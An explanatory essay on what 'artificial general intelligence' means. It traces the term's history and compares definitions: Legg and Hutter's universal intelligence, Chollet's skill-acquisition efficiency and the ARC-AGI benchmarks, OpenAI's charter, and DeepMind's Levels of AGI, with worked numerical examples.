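# Artificial general intelligence: what the term means, whether it is likely within ten years, and whether it could arise from combined special-purpose systems

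## What was the term "artificial general intelligence" coined to name?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly human-level ability across the whole range of mental tasks. Companies name it as their goal and governments refer to it in policy documents, but researchers have not agreed on a definition. According to IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from a large engineering association, there is also no agreed test for whether a system has achieved it.

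A special-purpose system, which many writers call "narrow AI", is an AI system that its makers build or train for one kind of task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess, and nothing in it was of any use for following a recipe or reading a contract. A person who takes up chess at ten, learns to cook at twenty and qualifies as a lawyer at thirty has general intelligence, because one mind learned all three things and nobody had to rebuild it in between. This person would lose to Deep Blue every time, but some of what they learned from chess, such as thinking several moves ahead, is still useful in court.

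Narrow AI systems are more efficient than flexible ones. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, pointed out that Deep Blue would not have become champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose patients. For most of the history of AI, the people paying for the work preferred efficiency.

### From one ambition to many programs

The term "artificial intelligence" did not at first need the word "general", because the field's founders were already aiming for general intelligence. Computer History Museum's *The 1956 Dartmouth Workshop and its Immediate Consequences* identifies *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, by McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), as apparently the first place where the term appeared. In the proposal, they asked for two months and ten men. They conjectured that "every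 aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They hoped to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group might make a significant advance on at least one of these over a summer.

Some early programs aimed directly at that goal. The General Problem Solver split a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until each could be handled by a simple rule of thumb. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and sums in which letters stand for digits. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, objected that these are hardly general problems, since the program learned nothing from solving them. For Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in the mid-1980s, trained staff typed common-sense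 knowledge into a computer as statements of formal logic. This was an enormous job, and according to Pennachin and Goertzel the project drifted towards a useful database with a specialised reasoning program attached.

Forecasts were much more ambitious than the results. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recounts.

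Wang (2007), a researcher who kept working toward general systems, writes in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* that the mainstream gave up on them during the 1970s and 1980s and turned to particular problems with particular solutions, partly because the original problem had proved so hard. The change produced programs that worked, but it also left the name "artificial intelligence" attached to chess engines and medical diagnosis software, and some of the field's founders disliked the result. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) open their book *Artificial general intelligence* by quoting Minsky's complaint in 2000 that the field had "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

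### Two coinages

By then Mark Gubrud, a writer outside the field, had already put the three words together in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud was worried about arms races. If factories could copy themselves, and machines could run them without human staff, then a country that fell a few days behind in a military build-up might never catch up. Gubrud used the term for the machines that would replace the staff. The paper defines them as machines that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do the work of a human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Its examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. Such systems need not resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they can do the job.

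Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the term. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on ambitious AI research under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel tells this story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, and Voss's chapter for the collection supports it. The chapter went online in August 2002 and gives the forthcoming book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later, and in an interview with MIRI, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), described the earlier use as "in passing". That is a little unfair, since the paper has the phrase in its abstract and defines it in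 the text, but nothing suggests that Goertzel's group had read it when they chose the title.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but Goertzel had two objections to that name. It implied that other AI was weak, which seemed an insult to the people who had built Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really does have one. "General intelligence", by contrast, recalled the *g* factor, the psychologists' name for whatever explains why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

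That link leaves the term open to dispute, because the *g* factor is itself controversial. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Gopnik argues that different problems call for different abilities, and that some of these abilities conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, and for related reasons they plan badly. Goertzel had already conceded part of this, writing that no real system will be totally general, though some are more general than others. On that reading, "general" is like "tall", which makes sense as a comparison even if nobody can say exactly where it starts to apply.

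The book's contributors differed somewhat from Gubrud, and from one another, in what they meant by the term. Gubrud's test was whether a machine could replace a person at work. Voss's was "the ability to learn anything", at least in principle, and he considered the capacity to acquire knowledge and skills far more important than already having a large stock of them. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a program that solves complex problems in many domains and also runs itself, with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings". Their definition is far more demanding than the ones most companies now use, and Gubrud had expressly rejected any such requirement.

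None of them specified what a system would have to do to count as AGI. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later volume on the foundations of the field, treated the exact definition as one of the things the field had to work out. The term named a direction of research, and its users wanted to distinguish their work from everyone else's. Wang reports that for many of them "AGI" was simply the original "AI" with a letter added. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the term was an attempt to get back to the field's first goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time. She adds that many of the supposedly limited projects, including game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence. She has a point, and it makes the loose definition easier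 to understand, because a name for a research community can be vague and still be useful. The vagueness became a problem when people began using the same term for an achievement to be reached.

### Breadth and level

Much of the confusion about AGI comes from running together two questions: how many kinds of task a system can do, and how well it does them. Call the first breadth and the second level. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the two are independent, and gives the pocket calculator and the first large language models (programs that produce text) as opposite cases. Adding an ordinary person and a hypothetical machine gives this picture:

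| | Breadth | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic and nothing else | Far above any human |
| Early large language model | Almost anything a user can put into words | Often poor, sometimes barely coherent |
| Typical adult | Very wide, and wider with practice | Ordinary at most things, skilled at a few |
| Superintelligence | At least as wide as the adult's | Far above the best humans at nearly everything |

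As usually described, AGI belongs in or near the adult's row. Superintelligence requires a higher level than AGI, but not more breadth.

Some disagreements about whether AGI already exists depend entirely on this distinction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived "when we started to have language", because people could then ask a model to do an unlimited range of things. Someone who cares only about breadth can accept this, but someone who also expects the performance of a competent adult cannot, at least for the early models, though the two may agree completely on what those models could do.

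Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether the machine is conscious. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, treats "AGI" and "superintelligence" as synonyms for an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant domain.

Gubrud's paper contains a reason why people easily confuse human-level intelligence with superhuman capability. A machine that could reason as well as a person would not get tired or distracted, would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. Matching human intelligence would therefore probably mean surpassing human capability. This is a good argument about what would follow from AGI, but it doesn't make the two ideas the same. A thousand copies of an average lawyer would clear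 a backlog very quickly but might still lose a case to one excellent lawyer.

Pennachin and Goertzel remark that human intelligence is itself "not all that general". Most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but do much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation, because evolution equipped them for social life. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". It serves as the standard because people are the only available example of broad intelligence and because machines might take over their work.

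In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind turned the two dimensions into a grading scheme, with six levels of performance and a separate division between narrow and general systems. Scientific American noted that the scheme did not specify how many tasks, or which ones, a system must be able to do to count as general.

### The working vocabulary

A *model* is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts over many examples, in a process called training, until the outputs are good enough. Some models are special-purpose systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A large language model also trains on a single task, predicting the next word in a passage of text, but doing this well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so the finished model can translate a letter, suggest a recipe or explain a clause in a lease. That makes it a *general-purpose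 model*, a single trained model that people can ask to do many kinds of task. Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, lists landmark systems from the Mark I Perceptron of the 1950s to AlphaFold and finds that each had one particular purpose, so people were generally surprised when language models turned out to have many.

An *agent* is a language model set up to keep working toward a goal instead of stopping after one answer. Software gives the model the goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action, until the job is finished or something goes wrong. This software, which also supplies the model's other inputs and memory, is called the *harness*.

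A harness can change what a system is able to do. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site about OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, reports that scores on one set of problems differed by up to 37 percentage points depending on the interface. A speaker at the World Science Festival credited harnesses with most of the progress of the last couple of years, and described them as old-fashioned programming (loops, conditions, code interpreters) under a new name. The Huxiu figure doesn't establish that harnesses account for most of the progress, but it does mean that the question "is this model an AGI?" is incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

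Scores like these come from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with each other or with people. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* likens benchmarks to student exams, and they have similar weaknesses. A system may have seen the questions, or similar ones, during training. Also, a person who passes the bar exam can probably interview a client and notice when the client is lying, because these abilities tend to occur together in people. Mitchell points out that they need not occur together in machines, so a machine's score can be weaker evidence of its other abilities than the same score from a person.

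### What people still dispute

The oldest dispute about AGI is over what counts as AGI. Gubrud judged a machine by the jobs it could do and Voss by its ability to learn, so a machine could meet one standard without meeting the other. The dispute has become a practical matter since OpenAI suggested, when it released Astra in September 2026, that AGI had arrived or was about to.

People who think artificial general intelligence has not arrived disagree about how soon it will, including whether it is more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2036. Their answers depend on what they would count as artificial general intelligence, so a forecast that doesn't define the term is hard to use.

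The remaining dispute is over whether AGI must be a single system. Almost everyone in the 2002 group pictured it as one system with one design. Pennachin and Goertzel doubted that solving small problems separately would add up to a mind, because the best way to build a part in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside a whole. Voss expected specialised research to produce AGI eventually, but slowly and inefficiently. Others have since proposed that a collection of specialised systems might have general ability though no single member does, as in Eric Drexler's model of AI as a growing set of services. An agent that uses a calculator for arithmetic is already a small step in that direction.

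## Can AGI be defined as the ability to learn anything a human can?

Voss described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything", but the phrase gives no way to compare how much of it two systems have. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wrote a formula to measure how well a system performs across every environment a computer could simulate. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wrote a formula to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. He also built a test, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored within 0.1 percentage points of perfect on the test's latest version, under one of two sets of conditions.

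### Doing well in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, including a person pressing buttons. On each turn the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. Nobody tells the agent the rules. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, but if the coins were biased, a good player would eventually notice and change the guess.

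The formula adds up the agent's results over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent and μ is one environment.
- Σ means "add up over every environment in the set". The set contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
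- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which means the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave the simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

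Suppose that only three environments existed, with complexities far smaller than real ones would have. A chess program and a simple learner might then score as follows:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between two buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Give up a small reward now for a larger one next turn | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
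| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Universal intelligence (Υ) | | | 0.001 | 0.116 |

Although the learner would lose every game of chess, its universal intelligence is more than a hundred times as high. Legg and Hutter likewise ranked Deep Blue below an agent that merely keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that fits its observations so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

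Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system either. Confirming an environment's complexity would require checking that no shorter program describes the same environment. Some shorter programs run forever, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. Legg and Hutter accepted this and compared their measure to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern, which is a good definition even though no set of tests could rule out every pattern. For a practical test, they suggested generating environments at random and weighting each result by the length of the environment's program. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) addresses how a computer could estimate Υ.

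The weights are a more serious problem. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. If the language in the example had a one-bit command for chess, the weight of chess would be 1/2, and the chess program would score 0.5 to the learner's 0.116. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but had no way of picking the right one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal greatly affects the result, because with equal weights the learner in the example would score only 1.3 times as high as the chess program, instead of more than 100 times as high.

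The formula also doesn't refer to people, which Legg and Hutter considered a virtue. They even wondered whether a human would score very well, since much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input. So a machine could have a higher Υ than any person and still be unable to learn contract law. That may be reasonable for a measure of intelligence in general, but AGI is supposed to mean human-level ability, and Υ would need a human threshold and a human list of tasks before it could define AGI.

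### Skill that data can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a measure of intelligence must start by stating its scope, and that for AGI the sensible scope is what humans can learn. The scope has to be stated because even human intelligence is specialised: people are good at finding a short route between a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route.

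Chollet thought that, within that scope, skill is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. A person can become good at chess only by learning it, but a machine's developers can produce the same skill by writing the knowledge in, or by supplying so much practice data that it includes something close to every situation the machine will face. In the extreme case, the machine is just a table that stores a good move for each situation and looks up the nearest match. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, but it would be useless at a new game that its data didn't cover.

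OpenAI Five was a real system with some of this weakness. It practiced the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found, within days, ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how well a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

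skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the scope, with more weight on the tasks that people value more. *Priors* are the share of a good solution that the system already contains when it starts on the task. *Experience* is the relevant new information that it receives while learning, on the same scale. A slow learner who needs the same lesson ten times has all ten counted, while a quick learner is not charged for repeats after getting the point. *Generalisation difficulty* runs from 0 to 1, and is the share of the solution that would still be missing if one had only the system's starting knowledge and the simplest method that worked in practice. If the exam repeats the practice questions, it is 0.

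With invented numbers, suppose that three programs each end up winning 90% of their games at a new card game:

| | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Slow learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.15 |
| Program with the solution written in | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three programs would perform equally well in a tournament. By Chollet's formula, though, the quick learner is six times as intelligent as the slow one, and the third program, which learned nothing, has no intelligence. This difference would start to matter if the rules of the game changed.

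Legg and Hutter had considered including efficiency in their definition but decided against it. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. They accepted even a machine that looked up its answers in an enormous table, as long as it did well in a wide range of environments. Chollet would score such a machine close to zero. The two views are closer on learning speed, because an agent that takes a long time to work out an environment collects less reward there, which also lowers Legg and Hutter's Υ.

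Chollet's formula depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. He offered it as a guide to building tests.

### Games without instructions

The first test was a set of puzzles called ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or schooling. They rely only on knowledge Chollet took to be inborn: that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry.

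The puzzles remained difficult for AI systems for several years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the foundation that now runs the tests, reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% with a brute-force search, and that the best competition entry of 2024 reached 53.5%. Then companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the Anthropic model of that name had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025.

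The foundation believes that some of this progress came from training on very large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not the companies intended it. Its evidence is a small detail in the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, but it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. If a developer can generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, the test puzzles are no longer new, and developers can once again produce skill by adding training data.

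ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the third version on 25 March. It consists of simple video games in which the player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press one of a few keys or click on a square. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so a player who gets through the first by luck will usually get stuck. The designers keep most of the games private, and those are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

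Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of them completed. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this test, so a typical person would not necessarily finish them all. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, so it is a somewhat stronger standard than the average person's performance.

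A system's score for a level is the square of the number of actions people need divided by the number the system needs. If people need 10 actions, a system that also needs 10 gets 100%, one that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 50 gets 4%. The run stops after 50 actions. Later levels count for more, and the rules limit the extra credit for using fewer actions than people. Because the ratio is squared, a system that finished every game with twice as many actions as people would score about 25%, but so could one that finished only a few games very well, so the percentages are not shares of games solved.

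When the test came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, at 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next models scored lower, GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. They often mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions following the wrong rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken rule that clicking teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, and the model never recovered, which illustrates Chollet's distinction between skill and learning on a very small scale.

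The scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, as The Decoder reported, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### One model, two scores

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The standard one carries forward only the notes that Astra writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations.

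Each of the two headline figures is the best of six runs with different settings for how much Astra reasoned. With the adapter, the setting made little difference, and scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. In the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, with the best result at the highest setting. This suggests that Astra could work out the games in both cases, but that in the standard harness it lacked a reliable way to retain what it had worked out.

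The higher score is more relevant to whether a system can learn as a person does, but the standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it gives them all the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed in the standard harness. But that harness interrupts a model's memory between moves, and nobody tests people that way. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation originally objected that the builders of special harnesses put their own knowledge of the games into them. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game and left it at 0% on another. The adapter, by contrast, contains no advice about the games, and it worked on nearly all of the private ones.

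In its adapter run at the highest reasoning setting, which scored 98.6%, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games, and acknowledges that it was wrong.

Even so, the foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof. This follows from ARC Prize's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. One clear failure shows that a system doesn't meet that standard, but success at one kind of task doesn't show that it can learn the others. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, the same action always has the same effect, and nothing in them resembles negotiating a contract or raising a child. The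 drawback of the definition is that no finite number of tests can confirm that a system meets it. People will eventually have to decide that they have tried enough kinds of task, and Chollet's theory provides no rule for deciding when.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry, that tests of this type may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. The older puzzles provide some evidence for this. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe CompressARC, a network with 76,000 adjustable numbers, where language models have billions. For each puzzle, it starts from random settings and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1. The network learns remarkably efficiently but can do nothing else. This doesn't refute Chollet's definition, which averages over a scope of tasks rather than one kind of puzzle.

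### Should earlier training count against a system?

A language model has read far more than any person could, so it seems unfair to call it a fast learner. Chollet's formula lowers a system's score for earlier training, but only for training that is relevant to the task. Having memorised a million recipes would barely lower a model's score for learning a new game. Nobody knows how to measure how much of a model's training is relevant. Chollet advised comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, which rules out comparing a language model with a person.

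The designers of ARC-AGI-3 dealt with this by making the games new and starting the count at the first move. Anything a system learned before then doesn't count against it, provided it was about something else. This seems fair, because the human players also arrived with decades of experience and whatever evolution had given them. But the test is valid only if the games really are new. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could train a model on large numbers of imitation games. ARC Prize reports no sign that OpenAI did so, and regards Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalisation.

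In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues gave a better reason to count training data against a system. They argued that AI reasoning was reliable only where the training data covered the subject and software could check the answers. Human reasoning, they wrote, does not depend on knowledge in the same way. If they were right, a language model's breadth would depend heavily on people collecting data and building checking software for one field after another. Astra's success at games that require almost no knowledge is evidence against the strongest version of their claim, though software can also easily check results in games.

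How much training a system has already had matters less than whether it needs more training for the next skill. A person who had to repeat childhood before every change of job would not be a general learner, however good they became at each job. A model that learns a game but forgets it by the next session falls short in a different way, which is the problem of continual learning.

### Actions, money or energy

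The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark counts only actions that affect the game. A system can reason for any length of time between moves, and neither the time nor the electricity it uses affects its score. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this an "opinionated decision" and argues that counting actions penalises blind trial and error. It also argues that this allows a direct comparison between people and machines, which have few other countable measures in common.

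Astra needed about half as many actions as people did, but it cost roughly twenty times as much per game. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

ARC Prize suggests that energy might be a fairer basis for comparison, since most of the fee paid for people's time and willingness to turn up. It estimates that a tester's brain used 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game. The $342 figure is about half a million times as much, but it is the retail price of a commercial service, while the figure for the brain is a running cost. ARC Prize doesn't say how much electricity Astra used, which a proper comparison would need.

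Others have tried to build such resource requirements into the definition. *A Matter of Time* (2026) divides the skill a system gains by the sum of the data, energy, development and time required, so someone must decide how to weigh hours against kilowatt-hours. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) avoids this by using a single physical quantity, the work a system dissipates while learning. Chollet had listed computation, time, energy and risk as alternatives in 2019, and thought they would matter for particular applications.

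For defining AGI, the number of actions is the best of these measures because it shows how much experience a system needed, which is what "learning as efficiently as a human" naturally means. Price is a poor substitute, since a company could improve its model's score just by offering a discount. The rat is a good argument against using energy, since a creature that learned everything a person can on a tenth of the food would be no more intelligent than a person.

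*Intelligence as Useful Structure* points out a further limitation of any measure of learning efficiency, which is that a system that has stopped learning has an acquisition efficiency of zero, however much it can already do. Someone who needs a contract translated by this afternoon wants a translator who already knows French, and will not much care how long the translator took to learn it.

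## Can AGI be defined by the work a system can do?

Performance definitions of AGI judge a system by how well it does its work, regardless of how it gained the ability. Similarly, someone who needs a contract translated wants a good translation and has no reason to ask how the translator learned French. The best-known performance definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

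### What OpenAI's charter leaves open

*AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese commentary, identifies three conditions in the charter's definition: the system must cover a wide range of work, do it better than people, and do it with a high degree of autonomy. The charter doesn't explain how to check any of them, so its definition may be harder to apply than employers' everyday judgments of work suggest.

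"Most" work could mean most jobs or most of the pay. Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Sixty build houses, clean or nurse for $30,000 a year each, and forty work at computers for $80,000. A system that outperforms all the computer workers and none of the others can do 40% of the jobs, but those jobs account for 64% of the pay. It is therefore AGI only if "most" refers to pay. If the definition excludes physical work, the same system can do all the work that counts.

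Nothing in OpenAI's charter excludes physical work. But *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", notes that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that it did not have physical work in mind. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. A definition can also be narrowed without anyone announcing it. For example, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report, paraphrases OpenAI's definition as covering most economically valuable *cognitive* labour, although the word "cognitive" isn't in the charter.

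Pay is also an incomplete guide to what intelligence can do, because some work that takes intelligence, such as raising one's own child, is unpaid. Morris and colleagues mention artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, which may have no clear price, though they can affect book sales or a chief executive's success.

The charter doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform, or in what respect. Beating the average translator is much easier than beating the best one. A machine that translates slightly worse than either, at a hundredth of the price, might still take over most of their work. Some surveys of researchers avoid this ambiguity by using the term "high-level machine intelligence", which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

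Another uncertainty is whether the system must actually be doing the work. If the law allows only licensed lawyers to appear in court, a machine could be able to argue cases well but never be employed to do it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* concludes that economic definitions cannot settle whether the systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Morris and colleagues would count the ability alone. Their rule is better, because otherwise a change in the law could turn a system into AGI without any change to the system itself.

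OpenAI has not always used the charter's wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or autonomy. In 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that put less emphasis on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a grid of six performance levels and two kinds of system, narrow and general. The examples below are theirs and date from 2023.

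| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that passes tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and similar models |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and other voice assistants | None |
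| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold; Stockfish, a chess program | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at writing English, a system must write at least as well as half of the adults who are literate and fluent in English. To reach a level, a general system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, including ones such as learning a new skill. Morris and colleagues consider Competent AGI the closest match to most earlier ideas of AGI, and they put OpenAI's threshold two levels higher, at Exceptional.

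Stockfish is easy to place because it only plays chess and no human can beat it, but AlphaFold is harder. Morris and colleagues rate it Superhuman because it predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence better than the world's top scientists. However, scientists usually find the shape by experiment, and they check AlphaFold's predictions against the results. A scientist with a laboratory can therefore still give a more accurate answer, though far more slowly. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in such comparisons may use tools, and AlphaFold's rating depends on whether they may.

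GPT-6 Astra is harder still to rate. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists the scores that OpenAI reported, including 97.6% on a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 72.6% on operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test that 吴 considers closer to real office work. None of these scores is a percentile of human performance. Astra's AutomationBench score would make it at least Competent at that work if the median office worker would score 30%, but not if the median worker would score 90%.

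Even with the percentiles, the rating would depend on what "most tasks" means. Suppose that testers had compared a system with skilled adults on five kinds of task and got these invented results:

| Kind of task | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics | 99 |
| Translation | 95 |
| Programming | 92 |
| Running an office process | 40 |
| Learning a new job over several months | 5 |

If three tasks out of five are enough, the system is an Expert AGI, because it reaches the 90th percentile on three. If four are required, it is only Emerging, because its fourth-best result is the 40th percentile. No choice of proportion makes it Competent. Morris and colleagues declined to set the proportion, but expected it to be very high and probably below 100%, which would make this system Emerging. They also called the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality, so someone could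 argue that a system with the last result in the table isn't general at all.

The same problem affects Astra. It learned ARC-AGI-3's games quickly, but learning a game is different from learning a job over several months. Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it does only things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. On this scale, matching Goertzel would count in Astra's favor, even though his remark sounds like a reason to deny that it is AGI. He is a skilled adult, so a system that could match him at everything he does would be at least Competent at those tasks.

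How well a system performs also depends on how people use it. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most users found it hard to write instructions that produced its best images.

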